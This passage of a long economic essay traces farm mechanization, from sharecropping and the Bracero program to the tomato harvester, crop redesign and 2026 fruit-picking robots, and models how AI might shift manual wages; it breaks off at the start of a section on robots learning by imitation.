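Government policy had displaced many tenants even earlier. In 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, a New Deal agency, paid cotton farmers about $179 million to plow up 10.5 million acres. Planters then needed fewer tenants and rarely shared the money with them. Tenants farmed 81.9% of Mississippi Delta cropland in 1930 and 58.2% in 1940. Matthews cites an estimate by the economists Depew, Fishback and Rhode that a 10% increase in payments reduced the number of sharecroppers by 1.4% to 1.9%.

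Matthews exaggerates in describing the fields as "largely empty" when the mechanical picker arrived. In 1948 there were still enough people to pick all of Louisiana's cotton by hand. Enough workers had left to make the rest expensive to hire, but the rest still had jobs, and machines replaced nearly all of them within 24 years.

The timing of departures in the 1950s and 1960s is not enough to show whether people left for better jobs or because the picking jobs had disappeared. To test whether a labor shortage causes mechanization, economists need a shortage whose cause was unrelated to machines. They have two such cases, one caused by a flood and the other by a change in immigration law.

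### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and covered more than 25,000 square miles, much of it cotton land. Planters there depended on black tenants and laborers, and some used armed guards to stop them from leaving the relief camps. Many left anyway and did not come back.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. By 1930, the black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in the flooded counties relative to the dry ones, and it did not recover. Over the following decades, landowners in the flooded counties expanded their farms and mechanized more than landowners in the dry counties.

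The flood is better evidence than the rise in cotton wages, because where it struck did not depend on how ready a county was for tractors. Besides removing workers, the flood killed mules and wrecked buildings, and owners who had to replace them might have chosen modern equipment. But mechanization continued long after the flood, which fits a lasting labor shortage better than a single round of repairs.

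In the 1930s, landowners could already buy tractors for work such as plowing, but the mechanical cotton picker was not yet on sale, so they still needed people for the harvest. This may be why they tried so hard to keep their workers.

### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero program let Mexican men take temporary jobs on American farms, almost half a million of them a year at its height. The US government ended it largely to raise the pay of American farm workers.

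Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether losing the braceros raised farm wages. They divided the states into three groups, by whether braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers, a smaller share or none. Wages grew at about the same rate in all three groups, whereas they should have grown fastest in the states that lost the most workers if the shortage had raised pay. The study also found no sign that more Americans took farm jobs.

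California tomato growers switched to the new mechanical harvester within a few years. Growers in the affected states produced less of the crops that had no good machine, such as lettuce and asparagus.

Higher wages make machines more profitable, but machines also limit how far wages can rise, which can explain why farmers mechanized without a clear rise in wages. If a tomato harvester becomes cheaper than hand picking when wages reach $2 an hour, a grower who has to offer $2.10 to attract pickers will buy the harvester instead. When many farms are close to this break-even wage and lose workers, they buy more machines and raise pay very little.

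The same limit would apply to manual work after a breakthrough in AI. Wages could rise a long way in jobs that no robot can do, but in jobs that robots already do well, they could not stay far above the break-even wage unless robots were in short supply.

### Do labor shortages lead to new inventions?

Under the adoption rule, farmers buy an existing machine when labor becomes expensive. Induced innovation is the broader idea that expensive labor also leads inventors to create machines that save it. The economist John Hicks proposed this in 1932, and later historians used it to explain why nineteenth-century America, where workers were scarce, used more labor-saving machines than Britain.

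San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops by searching the patents' text. After the Bracero program ended in 1964, patents rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on braceros, compared with other crops. The rise was larger for labor-intensive tasks. However, changes in farm values suggest that farm owners lost more from the labor shortage than they gained from the new technology.

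This is good evidence that scarce labor leads inventors to look for ways to save it. But a patent doesn't guarantee a working machine, as the eighty years of failed cotton pickers show. People still harvest most fresh fruit by hand, sixty years after the braceros left. A labor shortage can get more engineers to work on a problem, but they may still need decades to solve it.

The economist W. E. G. Salter raised a theoretical objection in 1960. A business wants to reduce its total costs, and a dollar saved on fuel is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. So high wages alone do not explain why inventors would favor labor-saving machines.

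Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, gave a more exact condition. Scarce labor encourages technologies that reduce the value of an extra worker and discourages those that increase it. A robot that picks apples reduces the value of an extra picker, so growers want it most when pickers are hard to find. A better picking bag that lets everyone pick 10% more increases that value. The bag is worth twice as much to a grower with 100 pickers as to one with 50, so a labor shortage makes it less profitable to invent.

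Market size also matters. According to Choices, fewer than 8,500 US farms grew strawberries in 2022, on 73,500 acres, while almost 300,000 farms grew corn for grain, on 80.6 million acres. A company that spends $50 million developing a harvester would have to recover about $680 per acre of strawberries, but only 62 cents per acre of corn. However badly strawberry growers need workers, they therefore need a much larger saving per acre to attract the same investment.

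### Farm wages and guest workers in 2026

American growers now face some of the same choices. The H-2A program lets farms hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs, with no annual limit. The Department of Labor certified 17% more H-2A jobs in the first half of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier, according to AG Information Network's *Technology Decisions and H-2A Continues to Grow* (2026).

The government also made these workers cheaper to hire in October 2025, when it cut the federal minimum pay for H-2A workers. In California, the minimum for unskilled jobs fell from $19.97 to $13.45 an hour, according to Legal Ruralism's *The robots are coming to the Salad Bowl* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that often sides with unions, estimated that the cut would cost farm workers $4.4 billion to $5.4 billion a year. The United Farm Workers union sued over the cut.

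Under the adoption rule, this should slow mechanization. If a machine has no running costs, a wage cut of one-third raises the acreage needed to justify buying it by half. The effect in California is probably smaller, because the state's minimum wage was $16.90 in 2026. A fall from $19.97 to $16.90 raises the acreage by only 18%. If the machine has running costs, the increase is larger in both cases.

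Immigration enforcement works in the opposite direction. More than 40% of US farm workers are in the country illegally, and raids have removed some of them and frightened others. Farmers therefore have cheaper guest workers but fewer other workers, and it is hard to tell which change will affect machine sales more.

AG Information Network reports that California farmers are nonetheless looking for labor-saving technology because labor costs are rising and crop prices are low. Low crop prices may also make the machines harder to afford. Olmstead observed that farmers have usually bought machinery in good years, when they had cash, and put it off in bad ones. The adoption rule leaves this out because it assumes farmers can always borrow.

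Labor is a much larger expense for fruit growers than for most farmers. Labor costs equal about 12% of gross income on US farms overall and about 30% on fruit and tree nut farms, according to *Choices*. For apple growers, they have reached 60%, presumably of production costs, according to *US apple industry rallies for legislative relief* (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026).

If labor is 60% of an apple grower's costs, a machine that replaced half of that labor would cut total costs by up to 30%, before counting the price of the machine. Wages already give growers a strong incentive to buy one, yet people still pick the apples, which suggests that the machines are not yet good enough.

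Many growers would rather have more workers than robots. Dozens of them went to Washington in mid-2026 for the release of the Securing Agriculture's Workforce Act, according to Johnson's *For growers and employers, Thompson’s ag labor bill offers hope*. AG Information Network's *Ag Labor Reform 2026* (2026) reports that farm labor reform was still before Congress in its last session of the year. A law that gave growers a larger and steadier workforce would probably weaken the case for robots, as the Bracero program weakened the case for the tomato harvester.

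### Would AI make manual labor scarce or plentiful?

AI that automated only thinking could either raise or lower wages for manual work. People in a richer economy would want more houses, meals and repairs, which would push those wages up, but displaced office workers would look for manual jobs, which would push them down.

The three-input economy from the earlier example shows how large these effects could be. Cognitive labor, physical labor (P) and capital (K) start with equal cost shares, and σ is 0.5. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output (Y). If all quantities and wages start at 1, this gives

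manual wage = (Y/P)²

When cognitive labor becomes free, output rises to 1.5. If nobody changes jobs, the manual wage rises to 1.5², or 2.25 times its old level. If all the displaced workers take manual jobs, output rises to 2 but P also doubles, so the wage returns to 1.

The adoption rule also depends on the cost of machines. In this economy, using a unit of capital for a year costs (Y/K)², and that cost rises too, because every business wants more buildings and equipment at once.

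| | Output | Manual wage | Cost of using capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cognitive labor is free, nobody changes jobs | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Half of displaced workers take manual jobs | 1.8 | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| All displaced workers take manual jobs | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All take manual jobs, capital doubles | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| All take manual jobs, capital quadruples | 4 | 4 | 1 |

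In this example, free cognition at first gives businesses no extra reason to buy robots, because manual wages and the cost of capital rise by the same proportion as long as nobody changes jobs. If everyone moves to manual work, labor becomes a quarter as expensive relative to machines, which could delay the adoption of robots considerably.

The incentive reverses as the economy builds more capital. Once capital has quadrupled, its cost is back to normal and manual workers earn four times as much as before AI, so many more robots would be profitable. If nobody changed jobs, the same would happen once capital had doubled. Displaced workers therefore hold down manual wages while capital is scarce, which could last many years. At the saving rate Jones and Tonetti assume, even the first doubling takes about eight years.

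A lower σ makes the early fall in wages much worse. At σ = 0.3, free cognition raises manual wages 1.8-fold if no displaced workers move into manual work, but cuts them by 63% if all of them do. Even if only half move, manual wages fall by 22%. With σ this low, the extra manual workers add little to output because they don't have enough buildings and machines to work with.

The early 1930s are a partial precedent. Factory jobs disappeared in the Depression, many people went back to the land, and real farm wages had halved by 1934. That helped horses compete with tractors for several more years. But the whole economy was shrinking then, whereas AI would make it richer.

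Displaced office workers would not spread evenly across manual jobs. A former accountant could start work in a warehouse within weeks but would need years to become an electrician. So wages would probably fall most in jobs that take little training, including many of the repetitive ones that suit robots best. Those lower wages could delay the robots that are easiest to build. The greatest shortages could be in trades like plumbing and electrical work, where wages could stay high for longer but the work is hard to automate.

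The incentive to invent robots would also depend on the size of their market, which is roughly the total paid for manual work. At σ = 0.5, this total rises 2.25-fold if nobody changes jobs. It doubles if everyone moves to manual work, because twice as many people then earn the old wage. Either way, companies would gain more from inventing a robot cheaper than the workers. At σ = 0.3, the total falls by about a quarter if everyone moves, so companies would have less reason to invent one.

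## How were crops and farm work redesigned for machines?

High wages made growers want harvesting machines, but many crops could not be harvested by machine until people changed the plant, the field and the factory that bought the crop. The clearest case is California's canning tomato. A plant breeder spent nearly twenty years developing a tomato that could survive rough handling by a machine, and growers then switched to machine harvesting within about five years. Similar changes worked for cotton and sugar beet. They have mostly failed for delicate produce that people buy fresh, because shoppers would have to accept something different from what they buy now.

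### A tomato that a machine could pick

Workers used to pick canning tomatoes into wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010). Because the fruit didn't ripen all at once, crews went through each field three to six times (Runsten and LeVeen, *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, 1981). A harvester cuts off the whole plant and shakes the fruit loose, so it gets only one pass, and any tomatoes still green that day are wasted.

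Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began looking for a tomato that machines could harvest in the early 1940s, when the war had made farm workers scarce. He threw tomatoes onto a road to test their firmness and bred from the plants whose fruit survived, according to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*. In 1949 he teamed up with Coby Lorenzen, an engineer who said he knew nothing about tomatoes. De la Peña (2013) writes that their colleagues treated the project as a joke for most of the next decade.

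The tomato had to meet several requirements at once, and the early varieties each failed at least one. *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict* (Vandermeer, 1981) describes some of these failures. A 1943 strain could withstand the machine but ripened so unevenly that a single pass would probably have collected only 30% of the crop. A 1947 type ripened evenly but was very vulnerable to a common wilt disease. The next one resisted the disease, but its fruit was too small to sell. Hanna also wanted low, bushy plants, fruit that came off the vine easily, and an oblong shape, because round tomatoes rolled back down the sloping conveyor belt.

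Lorenzen's hardest problem was separating the fruit from the vine. The team tried fifteen methods over ten years, including combing, clawing and spinning. In the late 1950s another engineer, Steven Sluka, solved it with shaking racks like those that separate straw from grain in a combine.

Progress was slow partly because tomatoes take months to grow. About once a year, Hanna and Lorenzen drove to El Centro in southern California to try the latest machine on the latest plants. It usually crushed the tomatoes, and on the drive home they decided what to change next. The inventors of the cotton picker mostly had to accept the plant as it was, but when a problem was too hard to fix in the machine, Hanna could try to solve it by breeding a different tomato.

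Hanna examined about 2,000 lines of tomatoes before releasing the VF145, nicknamed the "square tomato", in 1961. That year the Blackwelder company, which had earlier built a sugar beet harvester, put the first 25 tomato harvesters into service.

Each early tomato harvester still needed about twelve people to ride on it and pick out green tomatoes, damaged tomatoes and clods of dirt as they passed on a belt. *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman 2012) reports that hand harvesting took 5.3 hours of labor per ton and the first machines took 2.9, a fall of 45%, although Huffman gives it as 60%. In the mid-1970s engineers added electronic sensors that recognized ripe fruit by color and jets of air that separated it from the rest. With these and later improvements, a machine needed only two to four sorters, and labor fell to 0.4 hours per ton.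 Machines took over the cutting and shaking well before the sorting, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

### Fifteen years of development, five of adoption

By 1964, Hanna and Lorenzen had worked together for 15 years, but machines harvested only 3.5% of California's canning tomatoes. In 1968, machines harvested 92%. The table's figures come from Runsten and LeVeen, except for the 1970 share, which comes from The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

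| Year | Share harvested by machine | Crop (million tons) | Harvest labor (thousand weeks of work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 367 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 3.0 | 379 |
| 1965 | 20% | 2.5 | 267 |
| 1966 | 70% | 3.1 | 289 |
| 1968 | 92% | 4.9 | 293 |
| 1970 | 99.9% | 3.4 | 155 |
| 1975 | 100% | 7.3 | 253 |

The end of the Bracero program in 1964 explains much of the timing of the switch to machine-harvested tomatoes, but growers also needed the canneries to accept the change. Almost all growers sold their crop under contracts that specified the type of seed and the quality of the fruit. Machine-harvested tomatoes came in bulk containers and at different hours, and they needed more washing and sorting, so canneries had to change their equipment and schedules. The major canners did little to encourage the harvester until the early 1960s. Once they accepted it, some bought machines and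 leased them to growers.

In Ohio, canneries had a large influence on whether growers adopted the harvester. Growers there had not adopted it, partly because their farms were smaller and their tomatoes went into juice and soup rather than paste. When farm workers went on strike, one large processor altered its plant to take machine-harvested fruit and used its contracts to make growers buy the machines.

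In California the harvester saved growers $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, after counting the cost of the machine, when tomatoes sold for about $25 to $35 a ton. Savings that large made growers willing to buy an unfinished system. Nearly all the machines from the first year of mass production had to go back for repairs. The tomatoes still ripened too unevenly, and growers lost a lot of fruit until breeders improved the plants after 1970.

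Growers also had to rebuild their fields. The harvester worked best on flat, well-graded land with rows at least 600 feet long, because turning around wasted time, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). Growers changed their planting dates, irrigation and weed control so that the fruit would ripen at the same time. "We are all going to have to re-learn how to grow tomatoes," one farm adviser warned. Much of the industry moved south to the flat land around Fresno.

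Vandermeer credits this speed mostly to planned research, in which breeders, engineers and food scientists met to identify problems early. By his count, California tomatoes went from 1% to 95% machine-harvested in six years, while cotton took thirty. He attributes the difference to cotton researchers working separately. Planning probably did shorten the development of the tomato harvester, but it explains the speed of adoption less convincingly. A few canners controlled the tomato contracts, so they could change a whole industry in one state much faster than thousands of cotton planters could change the South.

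Planned research also had mixed results in other crops. After the Second World War, the university's engineers chose crops to mechanize and worked with plant scientists on each, as the engineer Roy Bainer recalled in a paper published with Sims's *Introduction to the Symposium*. The crops included tomatoes, prunes, wine grapes, lettuce and asparagus. Machines now harvest the tomatoes, the prunes and a large share of the wine grapes, but people still cut head lettuce. California's white asparagus went mostly into cans, and its production moved to countries with cheaper labor. US canneries packed 80 million pounds of white asparagus in 1963 and only 6 million in 1970, as Taiwan took over the export market.

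### What the harvester cost workers and small growers

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, put the gross social return on research and development at about 1,000%, before subtracting the wages that displaced workers lost. The return would still have been high if those workers had been compensated, but the pickers had no union to demand compensation and received none.

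The harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, but it is hard to say how many people lost work because of the machine. At the peak of the harvest, 80% to 90% of the pickers had been braceros, who would have lost their permits with or without a harvester. The machine did eliminate jobs that other workers might have taken at higher pay. About 80% of the new sorters were women, whom growers paid around 20% less than the remaining hand pickers.

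Cheaper harvesting also helped the industry grow. By 1975 the crop was 2.4 times as large as in 1964, and harvest labor was only a third lower. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that new jobs in canning, transport and manufacturing roughly replaced the lost field jobs. But they doubt that many field workers got them, because the jobs mostly went to skilled and unionized workers. The electronic sorter, which growers adopted after strikes had pushed up wages, eliminated another 12,000 to 14,000 jobs without creating many new ones.

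Small growers had trouble making the machine profitable. Each early harvester could cover about 100 acres in a season, but 65% of California's growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes in 1964. The Henry Ford reports that the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82% by 1971. That seems too high, because dividing the state's tomato acreage by the average acreage per farm gives about 1,700 growers in 1956 and 650 in 1976, a fall of about 60%.

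More than half of that fall came before the harvester spread, since only 1,072 growers were left in 1964. The machine could still have hurt small farms, and De la Peña writes that most of the farmers who grew tomatoes in 1960 had been forced out by 1967. Both can be true if large new farms around Fresno replaced many of the old ones farther north.

In 1979 a rural action group and several farm workers sued the University of California, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reports. They argued that its work on mechanization used public money to help large agricultural businesses at the expense of workers and small farmers. A trial court ordered the university to give small family farmers "primary consideration" when it spent certain federal research funds. The California Court of Appeal's *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University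 of California* (1989) reversed the order because Congress had never required the university to give them that consideration.

The university won, but the dispute had already affected research. Around 1980 the US Secretary of Agriculture cancelled federal funding for work on labor-saving farm technology in California. Anger over the harm one machine caused can therefore delay development of the next, even when the first was very profitable.

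### Cotton, sugar beet and fruit trees

Mechanizing cotton farming required several changes besides a working machine. Stripping machines needed short plants whose bolls opened together, so breeders developed more varieties with those traits. Farmers sprayed defoliants, which make the leaves drop, to keep leaf fragments out of the fiber. Herbicides replaced the workers who had hoed the weeds. Machine-harvested cotton was damper than hand-picked cotton, so gins had to install dryers, according to PRINT.

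The dryers created a coordination problem because each gin served many farms. A gin owner had little reason to buy a dryer until local farmers had machines, and the farmers had less reason to buy machines until the gin could handle damp cotton.

Farmers can also move a crop to land that already suits the machine. Frank Inman, the cotton broker who described the Texas sleds in 1928, predicted that farmers would have to grow cotton that machines could harvest or stop growing cotton. Fields in his own state, Georgia, were small and hilly, while Texas was planting huge, level fields. Georgia had recently dropped from second to fifth among the cotton states. By 2018, a Texas farmer and one other worker could harvest 100 to 120 acres a day with a $700,000 cotton stripper.

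Mechanizing sugar beet required a change to the seed. A natural beet seed is a cluster that produces several seedlings, which workers had to thin to one with hoes. In 1943 California growers accepted seed that machines had broken into smaller pieces, and refineries accepted beets that a crude harvester had trimmed badly. By the end of the war, machines harvested the state's whole crop. Nationally, they harvested 7% of the crop in 1944 and all of it by 1958.

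In 1956, breeders perfected a beet seed that produced a single plant. Farmers could then space the seeds precisely and, in principle, stop thinning by hand. Yet people still did 40% of California's thinning in 1976. Beets need thinning in spring, when little other farm work is available, so labor was easy to find and cheap enough to delay the switch to machines.

Trees are slower to redesign because they live for decades. Wine grapes were fairly easy to mechanize because vines on trellises already grew in narrow rows that a tall machine could straddle. Apples and sweet cherries have traditionally grown on trees 20 to 25 feet high. Researchers in Washington State built an experimental harvester for both, but it needs short, Y-shaped trees. Huffman reports that it could cut the labor cost of harvesting cherries by 80% to 90% and bruise them less than hand picking does. To use the harvester,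 a grower with a healthy orchard of tall trees would have to cut it down, replant, and wait years for fruit.

Florida's juice oranges show that a crop can be hard to harvest by machine even when a few bruises don't matter. Ripe oranges hold tightly to the branch, so shaking them loose can damage the tree. Late in the season, shaking can also knock off next year's young fruit. Researchers found a chemical that loosens the stems, but regulators had not approved it by 2012. Machine harvesting peaked at about 7% of Florida's orange acreage in 2008–09, then fell as a disease weakened the trees and growers became unwilling to shake them.

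### Why people still pick fresh produce

Canneries crush tomatoes, so they can accept thick skins, odd shapes and some bruising. Shoppers buying tomatoes for salad are less forgiving. Hanna had to put a tomato's ability to survive the machine ahead of its flavor, and people who wanted fresh tomatoes scorned the VF145 when it reached them.

Uneven ripening is at least as serious an obstacle. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, describes a typical acre of fresh-market tomatoes that yields 1,500 boxes over four hand harvests of 700, 500, 200 and 100. A machine that destroyed the plants on the first pass would lose the 800 boxes from later harvests. Pickers cost $1,223 for the whole acre, so even a free machine would be worth using only if the lost boxes were worth less than about $1.53 each, or 6 cents a pound.

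Based on the same figures, with 25 pounds in a box, picking costs about 3.3 cents a pound, not counting the time workers spend waiting. Eliminating that cost would hardly change the price in a shop, so few shoppers would accept a tougher tomato in return.

Mechanizing the strawberry harvest could save much more, because hand harvesting costs about $615 a ton. But the berries are hard to pick by machine because they are soft, grow close to the ground and ripen unevenly. A machine that arrived in California around 2004 cut harvesting time by a third or more, according to Choices (2004), but it only assisted the pickers. A simple machine could replace the pickers only if breeders developed a firm berry that ripens all at once and buyers accepted its taste. Growers would also need to stagger their planting, because shops want fresh berries every week and can't store a glut the way canneries store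 tomato paste.

Romaine lettuce is difficult to mechanize because workers harvest, inspect and pack it in one operation. Sullivan (2025), in *A Tale of Two Valleys*, watched 14 people work in pairs across seven rows in California's Salinas Valley. One worker in each pair chose a ripe head within seconds, cut it and removed the outer leaves, and the other checked, cleaned and sealed it. Growers have tried to mechanize the lettuce harvest since the early 1960s, but a promoter of automation told Sullivan that machines harvest zero percent of the valley's head lettuce.

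Some machines can cut romaine, but they cut bad heads and miss good ones, and those that use water jets splash mud on the leaves. Buyers could make machine harvesting easier by accepting loose leaves instead of whole heads. Machines already cut most baby lettuce, which is washed and sorted at a plant before bagging. Buyers might not lose much, since romaine is often chopped for Caesar salad anyway. But growers pack whole heads in the field because customers pay for the freshness, and switching to bags would require new processing plants as well as a new harvester.

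Selling a crop fresh does not by itself prevent machine harvesting. Machines dig potatoes for both shops and factories, because potatoes are sturdy and farmers can lift the whole crop at once. Huffman cites an estimate that machines harvested about 75% of US vegetables and melons and 55% of fruit in 2000. The share was higher for crops that went to factories.

### What makes redesign fast or slow

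These cases suggest that people can generally reduce the skill a machine needs by changing the object it handles. But the change can take years of breeding or rebuilding, and may need the agreement of everyone who later uses the product. The VF145 tomato removed the need for a machine that could handle fruit gently, but breeding it took about twenty growing seasons, and it was useless to growers until canneries agreed to accept it.

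The speed of redesign depends heavily on how quickly people can test each new design. A tomato breeder gets one or two tries a year, while a fruit tree breeder may wait several years for a single result. Better planning could reduce the number of failed tries, but each plant would still need time to grow.

Warehouses are a useful test of the rule because they contain no living plants and often belong to one company. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made low, wheeled robots that slid under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker. The robots followed markers on the floor in an area closed to people, so they didn't need to recognize products or steer around people. Amazon could lay out a new building for them without asking its suppliers or customers to change anything.

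The rule fits this case fairly well. Once the new layout made the floor predictable, simple robots could do much of the walking. Workers still had to reach into the shelves, because the goods came in thousands of shapes and packages. To make those uniform, Amazon would have needed its suppliers to agree, much as tomato growers needed the agreement of the canneries.

Redesign should therefore be fastest in new buildings with a single owner. A builder could put the pipes of a new house where a robot can easily reach them, but few owners would tear down a sound house to make it easier to repair.

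## How well do robots do physical work today?

In late 2026, robots are good at traveling along a route and repeating a motion, but they are usually slower and less reliable than people when every object is different. Driverless taxis carry passengers in more than ten American cities, while people still pick nearly all fresh apples. AI has quickly improved what robots can do in laboratories but has not yet clearly sped up progress in orchards.

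### Picking apples

On average, the robots covered in a 2014 review, *Harvesting robots for high-value crops*, harvested 66% of the fruit, damaged 5% and took 33 seconds per fruit. The table compares three recent research robots with people.

| Crop | What the robot achieved | Robot's time per fruit | Person's time per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Picked 80% of the time | 7.5 seconds per arm | 3.6 seconds |
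| Strawberries | Picked 74% of ripe berries | 20 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Blueberries | Gripped 92% of clusters | 1.9 seconds (gripper only) | 1.1 seconds |

The apple results come from *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1,738 picking attempts in two Washington orchards in October 2025. The robot has two arms, one above the other, each a hollow tube with a soft silicone cup at the end. A camera finds an apple, an arm sucks it onto the cup, and the cup twists to break the stem. Most failures happened because leaves hid the apple or blocked the suction, or because a branch knocked the apple away.

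If its two arms never had to wait for each other, the robot would pick an apple every 4.7 seconds, allowing for the one attempt in five that fails. That is fairly close to a person's speed, but it excludes the time an operator needs to move the machine from tree to tree. The 80% success rate is per attempt, so the robot could pick more than 80% of the apples within its reach by trying again after a miss. People would still have to pick any apples it can't reach.

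The robot also damaged more apples than people did. After a month in cold storage, 2% to 5% of its apples had bruises, compared with 1.3% of hand-picked apples, and 12% to 19% had punctures, compared with 6.5%. About a third of the robot's apples had lost their stems. The conveyors caused some of the damage, since 10% of hand-picked apples that went through them also had punctures.

Whether such a robot would save money depends heavily on its speed. Gallardo (2025), in *Research on People and Machines*, models an eight-armed robot that picks 80% of a Gala apple crop and leaves the rest to a clean-up crew. Picking costs fall from $2,960 to $1,295 an acre. Allowing for fuel, repairs and lost sales, but not the price of the robot, the grower is $835 an acre better off. One robot covers about 54 acres a year, so it would be worth up to $45,000 a year.

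But Gallardo assumes that each arm picks an apple in 4 seconds. At the 7.5 seconds that Zhu and colleagues measured, the robot would need almost twice as many hours per acre. The extra fuel, repairs and operator's wages would use up roughly the whole $835, so the grower would gain almost nothing even if the robot were free.

Other estimates are also discouraging. *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* estimates that a grower could afford only about $248 per acre per year for a robot. It assumes that the robot picks 60% of the fruit, according to Washington State University's *Robotic Apple Harvesters* (2025). Tummers's *Evaluation Report* (2026) found that an apple robot in the Netherlands picked faster and more cheaply in 2025 than the year before, but still cost more per kilogram than hand picking.

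A faster machine may be close. *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers* (Clarridge, 2026) describes a prototype whose arms each take three to four seconds to pick an apple in testing. That figure comes from Danny Bernstein, whose company will host the prototype's orchard trials from spring 2027. If the arms sustain that speed through a whole harvest, Gallardo's assumptions will look much more realistic.

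### Strawberries and blueberries

Strawberries in open fields grow under leaves, so robots have trouble finding and reaching them. The robot in Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* uses a fan to blow the leaves aside, which raised the share of ripe berries it picked from 58% to 74%. But the robot took more than three times as long as a person, and its industrial arm is too expensive and delicate for most farms, according to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*.

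Companies report much better results. DailyRobotics, an Israeli startup, says its two-armed robot picks 30 kilograms an hour, two to three times as much as a person, and bruises about 4% of the berries (AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*). If a berry weighs 25 grams, that is one every three seconds. Harvest CROO, a rival, says its machine matched human pickers in Florida during the 2024–25 season (The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting*). AgFunderNews reports that most strawberry robots are still in trials.

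Strawberry growers have a stronger reason than apple growers to buy a robot. According to DailyRobotics, picking strawberries can cost $43,000 an acre per year in California. That is about 15 times Gallardo's figure for apples, so an expensive machine could pay for itself if it worked well.

The blueberry robot selects ripe fruit much as the cotton picker does. Ripe and unripe blueberries grow together in tight clusters, but the ripe ones come off more easily. In *CLASP*, Xia, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a gripper with two soft bands that close around a cluster and roll against the berries. The motors pull hard enough to remove ripe berries but too gently to detach the others, so the robot doesn't have to check each berry's ripeness by sight.

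The 92% success rate for blueberries means that the robot gripped 23 of the 25 clusters researchers presented to it, not that it harvested 92% of the ripe fruit. By itself, the gripper removed 32 berries a minute, compared with 55 for a person. But the design is cheap, with $3,326 in parts, and growers badly need a gentler machine because existing harvesters that shake the bushes severely bruise 16% to 26% of the berries, compared with 1% to 4% for hand picking.

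Robots do better when growers arrange the plants for them. Xia and colleagues cite an apple robot that picked 82% of the fruit in a well-pruned orchard and 65% in a dense one, using the same software to find the apples. Greenhouses also help. A gripper described in *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design* (2026) picked greenhouse cherry tomatoes in 92% of 50 trials, taking 8.4 seconds per pick. An earlier suction gripper took 5.3 seconds but succeeded only 66% of the time.

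### Farm robots in ordinary use

Farmers already rely on robots for jobs that need less delicate handling. Dairy farms have used milking robots since the 1990s. Each cow stands in a narrow stall, so the arm only has to find four teats in a small space. GPS-guided tractors have spread much further than robotic harvesters, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Some farms have driverless tractors, though these are expensive (CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers*).

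Weeding robots are also on sale. Carbon Robotics, for example, makes a machine that recognizes weeds and kills them with lasers. Weeding is easier than picking because the robot can destroy the plant instead of having to pick it up undamaged.

Companies can struggle even when their robots work. Clarridge reports that Carbon Robotics recently cut jobs. FarmWise built a weeding robot that was a technical success, but the company struggled financially, and the vegetable grower Taylor Farms bought it in early 2025.

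Robots in commercial use can also produce very little. Fieldwork Robotics has used robots to pick raspberries commercially at two sites in Portugal, but it was still trying to reach 2 kilograms an hour with a four-armed robot, according to the University of Plymouth's *Company makes significant progress with raspberry harvesting robots*. If a raspberry weighs 5 grams, that target is one berry every nine seconds for the whole robot.

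### Why several picking companies failed

Several companies closed because they ran out of money before they had a product to sell. Abundant Robotics shut down in 2021 after what it called promising trials of an apple picker (Courtney, 2021, *Abundant Robotics closes shop*). The company said the machine could pick an apple every two seconds. According to The Robot Report, however, it could reach only 50% to 90% of the fruit, so a grower would still have needed a crew to pick the rest.

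Another apple company, advanced.farm, closed before the 2025 harvest. Its founder estimated that it needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons to reach the market (Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*). Growers who had worked with the company thought it was close to succeeding, but apple growers were having a bad year, partly because of high labor costs, and could not afford to support it. Fruitnet reports that Muddy Machines, a British maker of harvesting robots, also decided to close when it could not raise more money.

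A lack of funding only partly explains the closures, because investors were putting far more money into other kinds of AI at the time. They may have doubted that the robots would work well enough or that enough growers would buy them. The closures show that high wages and a promising prototype may not be enough to bring a machine to market, but they don't prove that the technology was bad.

### Who will repair the machines?

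Farms that use more machines need more mechanics, who are already scarce. *A farmer shortage is forcing more automation in agriculture* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that broken tractors and planters pile up every spring and fall because dealers can't find enough trained technicians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of farm mechanics to grow by 11%, or about 4,500 jobs, between 2023 and 2033.

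That is a small number of jobs compared with the number of farm workers, so repair work is unlikely to offset the labor that machines save. Repair could still become a bottleneck, because a grower whose machine breaks down in harvest week may lose part of the crop. It is also hard to automate, since every breakdown is different.

### How robots learn from people

Engineers used to program most robots one motion at a time. Many newer robots learn by copying people instead:

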